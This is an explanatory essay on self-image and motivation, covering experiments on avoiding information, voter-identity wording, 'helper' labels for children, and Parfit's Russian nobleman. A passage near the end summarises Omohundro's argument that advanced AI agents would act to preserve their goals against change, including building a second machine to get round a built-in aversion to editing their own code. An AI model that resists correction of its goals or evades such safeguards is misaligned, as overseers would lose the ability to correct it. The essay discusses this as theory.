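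Those who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to act altruistically than those who were given the information. If people had skipped the information at random, the two groups should have been equally generous, so those who skipped it must have been less generous on average. This fits the idea that people wanted an excuse, but it also fits indifference, since someone who doesn't care about the other player has no reason to look. Indifference can't explain the fall from 55% to 39%, because indifferent people would have taken the money anyway, but inattention could.

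In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) separated self-image from inattention by changing one feature of the game. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the player went to a third person. The player still had to choose between A and B and could find out how the options affected the others, but had nothing to gain. Nobody in this condition needed an excuse for being selfish, so any avoidance of the information must have had another cause.

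Across six studies, between 62% and 73% of players avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and between 41% and 56% still did in the control condition. The gap was largest in a laboratory experiment with university students, where the rate fell from 62% to 41%, and smallest in a study where it fell from 65% to 56%. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference, between 9 and 21 players in every hundred, to concern about one's image, which would account for 14% to 34% of the avoidance. They caution against reading too much into the exact percentages, which varied from study to study.

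An earlier method gave much higher estimates. It compared the share of people who avoided information with the share who acted selfishly when they had it. In Exley and Kessler's first study, these shares were about 67% and 33%. The 34-point gap would suggest that image concerns cause half of all avoidance, but the estimate using the control condition is 19%. The earlier method wrongly counts everyone who would have been generous but skipped the information by accident.

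Players may have been less attentive in the control condition because none of the money was theirs. Exley and Kessler checked this by giving the player both payments. In one version of the game, option A was then worth 70 cents and B was worth $1.00. In the other, A was worth $1.10 and B was worth 60 cents. Players who looked could earn $1.05 on average by picking the better option, compared with 90 cents for those who chose A without looking. Even so, 55% didn't look, although looking was free. A wish to seem kind can't explain this, because all the money was their own.

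Changing the layout of the game had a larger effect than changing who got the money. In the usual version, people can choose A or B without ever deciding whether to look. When Exley and Kessler made them decide that first, avoidance dropped from 65% to 21%. Bénabou and Henkel attribute changes of this kind to self-image, arguing that it is harder to think of yourself as kind after actively refusing to find out whom you might hurt. But Exley and Kessler found a similar drop, from 45% to 20%, in a version where the player had no money at stake and choosing well for one person never meant choosing badly for the other. Much of the effect must therefore come from confusion, inattention or reluctance to click through another screen.

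These other causes may also help explain why results differ so much between studies. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found avoidance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, with a median of 44%. Putting the two decisions on separate screens reduced avoidance in one experiment and made almost no difference in another. Small changes in wording also had large effects in pilot studies, and no one has yet fully explained this variation.

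None of these comparisons fully separates self-image from social image. Participants might care what the experimenter thinks, even if no other player knows who they are. A 2009 study by Tara Larson and Monica Capra, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, prevented the experimenter from linking choices to people. Even so, 53% avoided the information, so worry about the experimenter is probably not the main cause. However, the study lacked Exley and Kessler's control condition, so some of those people may have been inattentive.

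### Managing what somebody else believes

When another person is watching, people have a second set of beliefs to manage. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, model this with a formula very like the one for self-signalling:

utility = α × own reward + β × other person's reward − δ × gap in beliefs

The "gap" is the difference between what the other person will believe about you after you act and what you want them to believe. Btesh and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same. The weights α, β and δ represent how much you care about your own reward, the other person's reward and their opinion of you.

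They tested the model on 99 people in an online game. Each participant was on the way to a work meeting when a character asked them to deliver something, such as a letter, to a friend in another village. The participant could take one of four routes. On the first, they delivered it openly and arrived very late. On the second, they delivered it without the character finding out and were less late. On the third, they secretly failed to deliver it and were only slightly late. On the fourth, they openly ignored the request and arrived on time. Each character's face showed how much they trusted the participant. Participants also learned from experience how easily each character changed their mind.

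Participants delivered the item about half the time for characters who already trusted them, but 79% of the time for neutral characters and 77% for distrustful ones. The arithmetic of belief explains why this might happen. In the model, a trusting character starts with a probability of 0.7 that the participant cares about them, and an open delivery raises it to 0.99. For a neutral character the probability goes from 0.15 to 0.92, and for a distrustful one from 0.1 to 0.96. A delivery therefore improves a trusting character's opinion by much less. (The model is too kind to people who break their word, because on the payoffs Btesh and colleagues assigned, an open refusal leaves the character's opinion unchanged.)

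Participants also delivered less often to characters who rarely changed their minds. They delivered 79% of the time to the most changeable characters and 63% of the time to those whose opinion never changed. When the character was not there to see anything, participants cared much more about being on time.

The full formula explained 62% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 25% when Btesh and colleagues removed the term for the other person's opinion. It worked far better for about half the participants (76%) than for the others (22%). The choices didn't affect anyone's pay, and a trusting expression is hard to tell from a happy one, so participants may partly have been trying to cheer up characters who looked sad.

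The secret delivery is the most interesting option for studying self-image. Participants often chose it, even though it made them late and earned them no credit. Btesh and colleagues attribute this choice to real concern for the other person, represented by β in their formula. It could also be self-signalling, since the participant knows about the delivery even if the character doesn't. Their formula has no term for what participants believe about themselves, so it can't separate the two explanations.

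Applied to self-image, the same arithmetic predicts, oddly, that the people most confident of their own goodness should be the most relaxed about small acts of meanness. The boat passenger who was unsure of their own generosity lost 0.4 of belief by choosing to pay $5. A passenger who is 99% sure of being generous would drop only to about 92%. With λ at 10, that drop takes away 0.7, so they can buy the photo for $5 and still come out 2.3 ahead. Bénabou and Henkel observe that, at the other end of the scale, the most zealous defenders of an identity are often the people least secure in it, such as adolescents, recent immigrants and new converts. But newcomers also have more to prove to others, so their zeal could equally come from the process that Btesh and colleagues describe.

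### Does the theory explain the value of a good self-image?

The self-signalling formula takes λ as given. It predicts what people will do if they already want to think well of themselves, but it doesn't explain why they want to, or why paying $5 for a photo counts as bad. Bénabou and Henkel also hold a person's actual traits fixed in their framework, to focus on how beliefs about those traits change, so passengers can come to think of themselves as less generous without becoming less generous.

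Bénabou and Henkel discuss four reasons a good self-image might be valuable. Thinking well of yourself may simply be pleasant. It may also let you look forward to future benefits, as when believers who have kept the rules of their religion expect a reward in heaven. Confidence can help people with weak willpower keep going, and people who believe in their own qualities find it easier to convince others. In the last three cases, the desire for a good self-image comes from wanting other things. Those three reasons can't fully explain the desire, because, as Bénabou and Henkel point out, dignity and self-image still matter greatly to the dying, who have little future left in which to benefit from them.

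Bénabou and Henkel say that the standard people hold themselves to is partly social. An army values courage more than a university does, and ideas about morality differ between societies and periods. People could acquire both the standard and λ through learned approval, the process in the example of reading and walking. λ would then be a learned value, but none of the experiments on payment or ignorance traced how participants had acquired their λ.

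Self-signalling can still explain how an identity grows once it has begun. Bénabou and Henkel call this an escalating commitment. Someone who works late for a few weeks may conclude that they are devoted to their job. This belief makes success at work seem more important, so they work still more, which strengthens the belief. They may end up worse off than if they had never started. In the model, only the person's belief about a fixed trait changes, so it can't describe how they may also come to love the work.

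Self-signalling theory also differs from Byrnes's account over why a selfish act is unpleasant. In that theory, the act hurts because people learn something bad about themselves from it. People who have known for years that they are stingy learn nothing from paying $5, so it shouldn't bother them. For Byrnes, the thought "me, paying too little" can be unpleasant every time it comes up, whether or not it changes what the person believes. He could explain chosen ignorance in a similar way: players don't click because they want to avoid the thought "me, taking four dollars from someone to gain one", regardless of what they would have concluded about their character.

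The two accounts are most alike in the case of what Bénabou and Tirole call mental taboos. Merely weighing up what one would gain by betraying a friend can be evidence of disloyalty, just as the betrayal itself would be, so people may refuse to consider it. But the accounts still differ about people who are certain of their own character, which an experiment could test. Researchers could ask people how generous they think they are and how sure they are of it, and some weeks later let them name a price for a photo. If self-signalling is right, people who are sure, in either direction, should turn down the photo less often than those who are in doubt. If the thought of paying too little is unpleasant in itself, people who are sure that they are stingy but wish they weren't should turn it down too.

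## Being a voter or just voting: experiments that change only what an act says about the person

In the experiments with photos and hidden payoffs, researchers changed what a choice would show about a person by changing the choice itself, so effort, confusion or embarrassment could explain some of the results. In a simpler kind of experiment, researchers keep the choice the same and change only the wording, asking some people about "voting" and others about "being a voter". Both groups have the same polling stations, candidates and tiny chance of deciding the election. If people care only about these things, the two groups should vote at the same rate.

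The noun might matter because people take nouns to describe something lasting. They judge their interest to be stronger and more stable when they say "I am a basketball fan" than when they say "I watch basketball a lot". The words "be a voter" should therefore draw attention to S(X), the thought of oneself voting, without making the trip to the polling station any less tedious.

This is the most direct way to test whether self-image motivates people, but a positive result would be stronger evidence than a null one. If asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout, the effect would be hard to explain without self-image or social image. If it didn't, self-image could still matter, because people asked about "voting" can also think of themselves as voters.

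### Two elections and 302 people

Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, gave people ten survey questions shortly before an election. One version asked "How important is it to you to be a voter in the upcoming election?" and the other asked how important it was "to vote". In the first experiment, with 34 people, those asked about being a voter were more interested in registering (4.4 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale).

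The team then checked official records to see who had voted. In California, 95.5% of the noun group and 81.8% of the verb group voted in the 2008 presidential election. In New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. Bryan and colleagues concluded that people are always managing their self-image and looking for ways to claim identities they value.

These effects are very large by the standards of election research. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) point out in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* that a single non-partisan letter raises turnout by about half a percentage point. Letters that put strong social pressure on people to vote raise it by 2.3 points on average. To produce the effects above, a noun in a survey would have to raise turnout about five times as much as the social-pressure letters do.

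The samples were also small. If the two California groups were equal in size, 42 of 44 people voted in one and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way, so an experiment of this size can only produce a statistically significant result if the difference it finds is at least that large. If the true effect is smaller, any significant result will exaggerate it.

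### A larger test by telephone

Gerber and colleagues had callers ask registered voters the same ten questions in the four days before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1% among the 2,236 people who heard the noun version and 31.1% among the 2,232 who heard the verb version. Allowing for chance, the noun could have raised turnout by up to 2 points or lowered it by up to 4.

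Another group heard only a short reminder that the election was coming and that many people would probably vote. Their turnout was 2.1 points higher than that of people who answered a question about grocery shopping, so a short message could influence turnout in these elections.

The noun did change people's survey answers, with the noun group answering more favourably on seven of the ten questions. People may have found being a voter more appealing than voting and still gone to the polls no more often. But the two versions asked about slightly different things, so the higher ratings may reflect only the wording.

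In *Psychologically authentic versus inauthentic replication attempts*, Bryan, Walton and Dweck (2016) objected that this was not a fair test. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and people may not take much pride in being a voter when there is nothing to decide. In a survey, they found that people thought being a voter would say more about them in a close race for governor than in a one-sided primary.

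Gerber and colleagues answered in *Reply to Bryan et al.* (2016) that the 2011 article had not mentioned any such condition. Turnout is usually harder to raise in big elections, because campaigns have already reached most people. Only 18.2% of the verb group in California had not voted, so to produce the reported effect, the noun would have had to get three quarters of the people who otherwise wouldn't have voted to do so. In the 2014 districts where a primary was decided by less than 5%, turnout in the noun and verb groups differed by only 0.2 points. Timing didn't seem to matter either. In *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, the accepted draft of their 2016 paper, they looked separately at 885 people who had finished the survey the day before the election and again found a difference of 0.2 points.

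### The dispute over which days count

Gerber and colleagues ran a second test online in 2015 with 3,078 people, this time in contested elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor in Houston. They reported that turnout was 2 percentage points lower with the noun, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalyzed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that the published analysis adjusted for 95 other variables, many of which nearly duplicated one another, and that this gave about 7% of the participants too much influence over the result. They also objected to the timing of the survey, which some people had taken on Election Day, possibly after voting, and others three days before it. They ran 1,200 versions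 of the analysis, and the median version showed a gain of 2.9 points from the noun. Among people who took the survey one or two days before the election, the median gain was 4.2 points.

The complaint about the adjustments is a good one, and it makes the 2015 result inconclusive. The argument about timing is weaker. In the simplest analysis of the people surveyed the day before the election, the gain was 5.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gain at least that large 3.6% of the time. But that figure counts only chance results in the noun's favour, and the ordinary two-sided test would double it to about 7%. Bryan and colleagues also found the effect's two-day limit in the data and had no prior theory that predicted it.

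Replication Index's *Christopher J. Bryan claims replicators p-hack to get non-significant results* (2019) accused Bryan in turn of "p-hacking" his original results, or trying different analyses until one came out significant. P-hacking isn't needed to explain the 2011 findings, though, because with samples so small, luck could have produced them.

### The 2016 presidential election

The next test avoided most of these problems. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed people online in seven states the day before the 2016 presidential election. Of the 850 people in the noun group, 75.9% voted, compared with 78.5% of the 828 in the verb group and 77.8% of the 541 who answered questions about shopping. These percentages include none of the adjustments that Bryan had criticised.

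The difference of −2.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% range from about −6.5 to +1.3. That excludes both the original 11 to 14 points and the later estimate of 4.2. (The intervals in the paper itself are one-sided and run all the way up to 100 points, so they can't exclude a large effect, although the paper claims that they do.)

Early voting would be a weak reply for Bryan, because even if a third of the participants had voted early, a gain of 4.2 points among the rest would appear as 2.8 points overall, which is still outside the range. He would do better to cite Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where the race was close. The noun group was 0.8 points ahead in those states, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so their results alone can't rule out a gain of 4 points.

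The results for single states also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among 223 people in Ohio, turnout was 10.7 points higher in the noun group, almost exactly the effect that Bryan and colleagues had found among 214 people in New Jersey. Among 290 people in California, it was 9.8 points lower. It seems unlikely that being a voter appealed to Ohioans but put Californians off, and both differences shrank by more than half when the researchers adjusted for things like age and past voting.

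### How large an effect is still credible?

These are the five tests of turnout, with rough margins of error worked out from the numbers of people:

| Election | People | Noun minus verb (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 2008, president | 88 | +13.7 | ±13 |
| New Jersey 2009, governor | 214 | +10.9 | ±10 |
| Three states 2014, primaries | 4,468 | −1.0 | ±3 |
| Four elections 2015, governors and a mayor | 3,078 | −2 (Gerber) or +2.9 (Bryan) | ±4 |
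| Seven states 2016, president | 1,678 | −2.6 | ±4 |

A simple way to combine the tests is to weight each by its precision. The average is then a gain of about half a point (range −1 to +2) with Bryan's figure for 2015, or a loss of about one point with Gerber's. So the noun probably has no effect on turnout, and a gain of more than about two points is hard to believe.

This calculation assumes that the effect is the same in every election, which Bryan denies. But by his own account, the noun should work just before an important election, and it didn't seem to work just before the 2016 presidential election. The later evidence therefore suggests that the first results were mostly luck. However, all five tests came from the two teams that disagree, and a third team might run the survey differently.

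FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two of the later tests and marks both as failures. At least one of those verdicts comes from the abstract of the paper reporting the test, so the entry doesn't settle the dispute over the 2015 data. In *Big if true*, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) more broadly question a body of research in which stimuli with little connection to politics supposedly change how people vote.

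Even if self-image does matter, we should expect a small effect. A change of wording can only sway people who are nearly undecided about voting, and on the day before an election most people are not. It would also have to remind them of something that ten questions about "voting" had not already brought to mind.

### Being a cheater

Bryan said in National Geographic's *The power of nouns* in 2011 that a label has to describe an identity people want, and that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" didn't seem desirable enough. The noun might work better when it names something people don't want to be. His team was also trying insults such as "energy hog", but had not yet succeeded.

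They had more success with "cheater". In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater* (2013), Christopher Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin gave people chances to claim money they hadn't earned. In the online version, participants tossed a coin ten times at home and got a dollar for every head they reported. Some read a request not to cheat, and others read a request not to be a cheater. Those asked not to cheat claimed more heads than luck would plausibly give them, while those asked not to be a cheater showed no sign of having cheated.

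Participants in this design had less reason to worry about what others would think, which is an advantage over the voting experiments. Official records show who voted, but nobody could check a coin tossed at home, and the researchers could detect cheating only in the group average. But "Please don't be a cheater" may simply sound sterner than "Please don't cheat", and that may be why people comply. After what happened to the voting result, the size of this effect also needs confirmation from large experiments by other teams.

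### The helper who spills the milk

If an identity can make an act more attractive, a failure that casts doubt on the identity might make the act less attractive, and researchers have studied this with young children. According to Medical Xpress (2018), a 2014 experiment found that four- and five-year-olds helped with more tasks, such as picking up crayons from the floor, when an adult had asked them to "be helpers" than when asked "to help". But the children in that experiment had not first tried to help and failed.

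Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2018), in *Asking children to "be helpers" can backfire after setbacks*, added setbacks in two studies with 139 children of the same ages. In the first, the children pretended to succeed at some tasks, such as pouring milk, and to fail at others, for example by spilling the milk. After the failures, children who had been asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than those who had been asked to "help".

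The researchers also looked at whether children would help again after something went wrong. Education Week (2018) reports that children in the "help" group were just as willing to help when it was difficult or brought them no benefit. Those in the "be helpers" group helped again only when it was easy and in their interest. They also rated their ability to help lower.

Marjorie Rhodes, the senior researcher, explains in New York Family's *How to Raise a Helpful Child* that asking children to be helpers makes helping part of who they are. If a child then spills something while pouring, the spill reflects badly on the child as well as on the pouring. The British Psychological Society's *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning* compares these children to those whose parents praise them for being smart, who may then avoid hard problems because failure would threaten that image.

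The learning rule from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose three rounds of praise have raised the value of "me, being a helper" to about 0.27, as in the example of the honest child, and the child then spills the milk and feels bad, with a reward of −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to about 0.14, so one accident undoes nearly half the gain from the praise. Because this value is attached to an identity, the loss makes every kind of helping less attractive, including picking up crayons, just as the praise had made every kind more attractive. If the child was thinking only about the milk, the bad feeling attaches to pouring milk, and picking up crayons is as appealing as before.

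This is a plausible explanation of a small set of results. The 139 children were divided between two studies and two wordings, leaving only about 35 in each group, fewer than in the California experiment on voting. The finding deserves the same caution until somebody repeats it with many more children.

It may also apply only to failures of skill. Spilling milk suggests that a child is clumsy rather than unkind, and the "helpers" did come to doubt their ability. A child who had refused to share a toy would have a different reason to doubt being a helper, and could remove that doubt by sharing the next toy. Self-signalling theory would predict extra effort in that case.

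## Parfit's Russian nobleman: when reflection preserves values and when it changes them

A child who has begun to doubt that they are a helper may still want to be one. Adults sometimes foresee a bigger change, in which they no longer want to be the kind of person they now admire. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, whatever he says later. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his corrupted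 later self.

In middle age the man asks her to revoke the document. Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can refuse because the craving clouds your judgment, but the older nobleman's judgment is clear. You may also still hate the thought of yourself smoking while you beg, whereas the older nobleman is comfortable with the thought of himself as a landowner. The young man has therefore committed himself against acting on a desire that he will endorse by the time he has it.

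This puts his wife in a difficult position, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. Similarly, if a general orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can think she is still bound only if she believes that the man releasing her is not the man she promised. Parfit thinks she could sincerely believe this. In his view, a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections over time, with no deeper fact behind them, and a great change of character weakens those connections. He admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, but a bank robber could not plausibly blame a robbery he committed this morning on a past self.

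The young man's ideals are reflectively stable, since he has examined them and would keep them if he could. He expects to lose them anyway, because wanting to keep a value doesn't guarantee keeping it. The older man may have examined his values just as carefully and may want to keep them just as much. The wife therefore can't use reflective stability to decide which of the two to obey.

### Gandhi and the pill

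Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, uses a simpler example of someone protecting his values. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it because he doesn't want the murders that would follow, even though he would be content with them after taking it.

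Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced artificial agent would reason like this. Such an agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its current goals. It can predict that if it changed those goals, it would work for the new ones instead. That future looks bad by its current goals, so the agent tries to prevent the change. This tendency is called goal preservation. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would actively work against its original goal.

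The young nobleman can make the same calculation. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that his ideals will fade, and a 90% chance that his wife would then keep her promise. Without the document, the peasants get the land only if his ideals last, a probability of 0.4. With the document, the probability that they get it rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, so signing is the better choice by his present values.

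The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals. If Gandhi judged it by the goals the pill would give him, he would not object to taking the pill. The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee how it will change. People go to university or have children knowing that this may change what they care about, but they seldom know how. They may be willing because they can't see what they would lose, or because they don't mind changing.

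Byrnes argues that an artificial agent that learns from reward has a reason to protect its current desires if they are about the future, however often its values have changed before. He therefore rejects the objection that such a history might make the agent more relaxed about changing again.

Omohundro allows for some unusual exceptions, because an agent has to store its goals physically. An agent might delete part of a very long list of goals to save space. A more unusual agent might have a goal about the stored goals themselves, such as keeping the number that represents its satisfaction at zero, and would do best by rewriting them. Omohundro credits a third case to Carl Shulman, another writer on artificial intelligence. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its enemies to deter them from attacking.

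He also imagines a machine built to feel sick at the thought of editing its own code. He expects the machine to treat this revulsion as one more obstacle and perhaps build a second machine to do the work. A planner that values only outcomes would respond this way. A planner that values thoughts might abandon the plan for a second machine as well, if making that plan still brought up the thought "me, changing what I am".

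### Why wanting something can itself seem good

According to the goal-preservation argument, a desire is worth keeping because of what it leads to. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes describes this as one of three ways in which "me wanting X" can come to seem good or bad. First, people who want X are more likely to get it. Second, other people may be able to tell what someone wants and treat them accordingly. Third, a person's own reward system may respond to their thoughts, which is how Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works. The nobleman's friends can't see into his mind, but his brain can reward him for thoughts he imagines they would admire.

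All three could make the nobleman glad that he wants to help the peasants. They differ in whether he would still care about keeping the desire once the land was irrevocably theirs:

| Why the desire seems good to him | Would he want to keep it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| It makes him more likely to hand over the land | No, because it has done its work |
| His friends can see that he has it, and trust him for it | Yes, while their trust is useful to him |
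| He is proud when he thinks of himself having it | Yes, while he imagines that people he admires would approve |

When a desire seems good only because it helps to achieve its object, the higher levels of Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires repeat the lowest one. Someone who wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting this until there is a cure, because losing the desire would make a cure less likely. They therefore have a reason to protect the desire.

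Approval doesn't have this effect, because it rewards the thought of wanting something rather than the result. If the nobleman's friends admire people who can change their minds, he will be glad to change his. Byrnes thinks people generally regard changes in their own values as normal and often good. He jokes that people describe such a change as "I came to a new realization" when it is their own, and as a failure to follow through when it is someone else's. People welcome growth and dread brainwashing, but their idea of which changes count as which can also change. For example, the nobleman would probably come to see the loss of his ideals as growing up, though he calls it corruption when he is young.

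Shulman's vengeful agent has a desire that is useful because others can see it. Byrnes mostly leaves this possibility aside, but he notes that it plays some part in human life because people are not very good at hiding their intentions. A landowner who only pretended to care about his peasants would have to keep up the pretence in front of his wife for years, and actually caring about them might be easier.

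### What reflection does to different agents

Byrnes expects reflection to change an agent more if the agent has Approval Reward. Such an agent's endorsed desires and its urges come largely from different rewards, so they often conflict. When the agent reflects, it can act on its endorsed desires by making plans against its urges, as when a smoker throws away their cigarettes. An artificial agent of this kind might change even more than a person, because it would have more ways to alter itself.

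An agent without Approval Reward would mainly have desires about things in the world. Byrnes thinks reflection would help it pursue those desires more effectively but would hardly change them. He allows for other complications, such as an "ontological crisis", in which an agent's picture of the world changes so much that its old goals no longer clearly refer to anything. Someone who lived to please God and then stopped believing in God is in roughly this position.

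An agent that wants both X and Y seems to pose a problem for this view. It could get more X by ceasing to want Y, and more Y by ceasing to want X, so reflection might leave it with only one of the two desires. Byrnes tentatively thinks it wouldn't, and gives the example of an agent whose goals have diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of X or Y adds less than the one before.

Suppose the agent has ten hours a day to divide between chess and gardening, and values a day with x hours of chess and y hours of gardening at

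U = ln x + ln y

The best division is five hours of each, which gives 2 × ln 5, or about 3.2. The agent keeps both desires and divides its time between them forever, because by its present values a day with no gardening is infinitely bad (ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero). If only chess counted, getting rid of the desire to garden would look like an improvement, since ten hours of chess would be worth ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and five hours only ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

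The agent can keep both goals even without the infinity. If it values each activity by the square root of the hours spent on it, an even split is worth 4.5 and ten hours of chess is worth 3.2, so it still keeps both. If every hour counts equally, the total is 10 either way, and the agent loses nothing by giving up gardening. An agent with two goals can therefore be reflectively stable, but whether a particular agent would be depends on how it values different amounts of each activity.

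The agent's wishes to play chess and to garden conflict only because it can't do both at once. Unlike the smoker with the craving, it doesn't see either wish as unwelcome.

### What the nobleman is protecting

On Byrnes's account, the effect of approval depends on the audience. This can explain why the nobleman's self-image makes him cling to his values, even though Byrnes says that approval creates no particular pressure to preserve them. If the nobleman admires a circle of young radicals who despise anyone who sells out, the thought "me, no longer caring about the peasants" is painful, and he will try to make sure it never comes true. With friends who prized an open mind, he might instead be curious about what he would believe at fifty.

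The nobleman also fits the prediction that reflection changes people, if the change is in what they do rather than what they value. After thinking about himself, he gives away a fortune he would otherwise probably have kept, while his ideals stay the same. Byrnes's argument explains how endorsed desires can override urges, but it gives no general reason for reflection to change endorsed desires. If those desires include loyalty to one's ideals, reflection may entrench them.

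Self-image isn't needed to explain the document, though. It gets the land to the peasants even if the nobleman stops caring about them, so a man who wanted only that result would sign it and could then give up his ideals. Even the dramatic speech has a practical use. The older man could normally release his wife from her promise, and the young man prevents this by persuading her that the older man will be somebody else.

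To find out whether self-image matters to him, we would have to ask what he would want after the peasants had the land for good. If he cared only about that result, he could take a pill that removed his ideals and lose nothing by it. If he regards the ideals as part of himself, he would still refuse. (The test isn't perfect, because a socialist with no land left may still have other work to do, and the ideals would help him do it.)

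### Would he really cease to exist?

The nobleman claims that he would cease to exist, and many people seem to think of identity in a similar way. The philosopher John Locke held that memory makes someone the same person over time, and some experiments support his view. *The moral self and moral duties* describes one that used a hypothetical case in which surgeons move a patient's brain into another body. Participants said that the patient was "still Jim" if his memories survived, but not if the operation erased them. This comparison can't show whether something other than memory matters more.

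*The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments in which people considered moral traits more essential to identity, the self and the soul than any other mental faculty. They also considered memory fairly important, especially emotional memories and memories of one's own life. Perception and other basic abilities mattered about as little as physical traits. Levine's *the self is moral* reports that when researchers asked what a soul would carry into another body, people chose moral character.

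People may have odd opinions about brain transplants and souls that don't affect how they see anyone they know, so Strohminger and Nichols later surveyed relatives of patients with brain diseases. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* lists dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis among the illnesses. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the loss of moral traits contributed more than the loss of memory to the 248 caregivers' sense that the patient's identity had changed. It was also the best predictor of whether the relationship had deteriorated. This makes the result harder to interpret, because "she's not the same person" may mean that the speaker can no longer be close to her.

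The nobleman fears a change for the worse. Goal preservation gives people no reason to fear a change for the better, because someone who values kindness would do more of what they value if they were kinder. Yet *Investigating the Moral Self* reports a 2016 study by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral improvement, like moral decline, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. Levine adds that people say they would decline a pill to improve their moral character, because taking it would mean abandoning themselves.

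If those answers are sincere, Gandhi's reasoning can't explain them. He refuses his pill because it would lead him to murder, and a pill for kindness would have no such consequences. Their refusal looks more like attachment to being the person one already is. But people may also distrust drugs that alter the mind, or think they are already kind enough. On the self-signalling theory, accepting the pill would also be unwelcome evidence that one's character needs improvement. And the pill was hypothetical, so people lost nothing by refusing it.

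Other findings suggest that people can welcome moral improvement without feeling that they are losing themselves. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on the "true self", the part of a person that people regard as most authentic. People across cultures tend to see it as good and moral, in others as well as in themselves. On this view, a thief who reforms has come closer to who he really was. His friends could say without contradiction that he is a different man and that he is finally himself, if they mean that his character has changed and now better reflects his true self.

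The nobleman and his older self could both appeal to the belief that a person's true self is good. Each thinks his own values are better, so each would see them as the true self and the other's as a distortion. The belief therefore predicts what both men will say, but it can't settle their dispute.

*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy, within the ordinary range, give moral traits less special weight, and sometimes none, when they judge identity. These people may also care less about approval, so Byrnes would expect something like this if imagined approval is what makes people care so much about their own character. A simpler explanation is that they find morality less important in general, and so pay less attention to it when judging identity.

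### How fast do surroundings wear a value down?

Byrnes acknowledges that approval can preserve values in some circumstances. A person's values influence whom they admire, and the people they admire influence their values. He thinks this loop can lock values in, though only mildly. A small model shows what "mildly" might mean. Let v be how strongly someone holds a value, from 0 to 1, and e how strongly the people around them hold it. Then

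v(t+1) = k·v(t) + (1 − k)·e

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person's existing values have in deciding whose approval counts. The remaining weight, 1 − k, goes to whoever happens to be nearby. This is the learning rule from the first section, with e replacing the reward and 1 − k replacing the learning rate.

Suppose the nobleman starts at v = 1 and moves among landowners who care nothing for the peasants, so that e = 0, and each step is a year. With k at 0.5, his ideals are down to 0.03 after five years. With k at 0.95, they fall more slowly, to 0.77 after five years, below a half in the fourteenth year, and 0.28 after twenty-five. At five years he might conclude that they are safe, but his loyalty only slows the loss unless k is exactly 1.

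The delay is shorter if his loyalty depends on the ideals themselves. A man who would be ashamed to abandon the peasants may feel less ashamed as he comes to care less about them. To represent this, let k be 0.95 when v is 1 and fall steadily towards 0.5 as v falls to zero. Choosing his company has the opposite effect. If he seeks out people who are nearly as radical as he is, so that e is always 0.9 times v, a weak loyalty does as well as a strong one:

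| Situation | v after 5 years | v after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak loyalty (k = 0.5) among landowners | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Strong loyalty (k = 0.95) among landowners | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Loyalty that fades with the ideals, among landowners | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Weak loyalty (k = 0.5) among fellow radicals | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The man whose loyalty fades resists change fairly well for a few years and then changes quickly. The man among fellow radicals shows how much a person's choice of friends can affect his values, although he drifts too, because his friends are always slightly less radical than he is. If they were exactly as radical as he is, he would never change.

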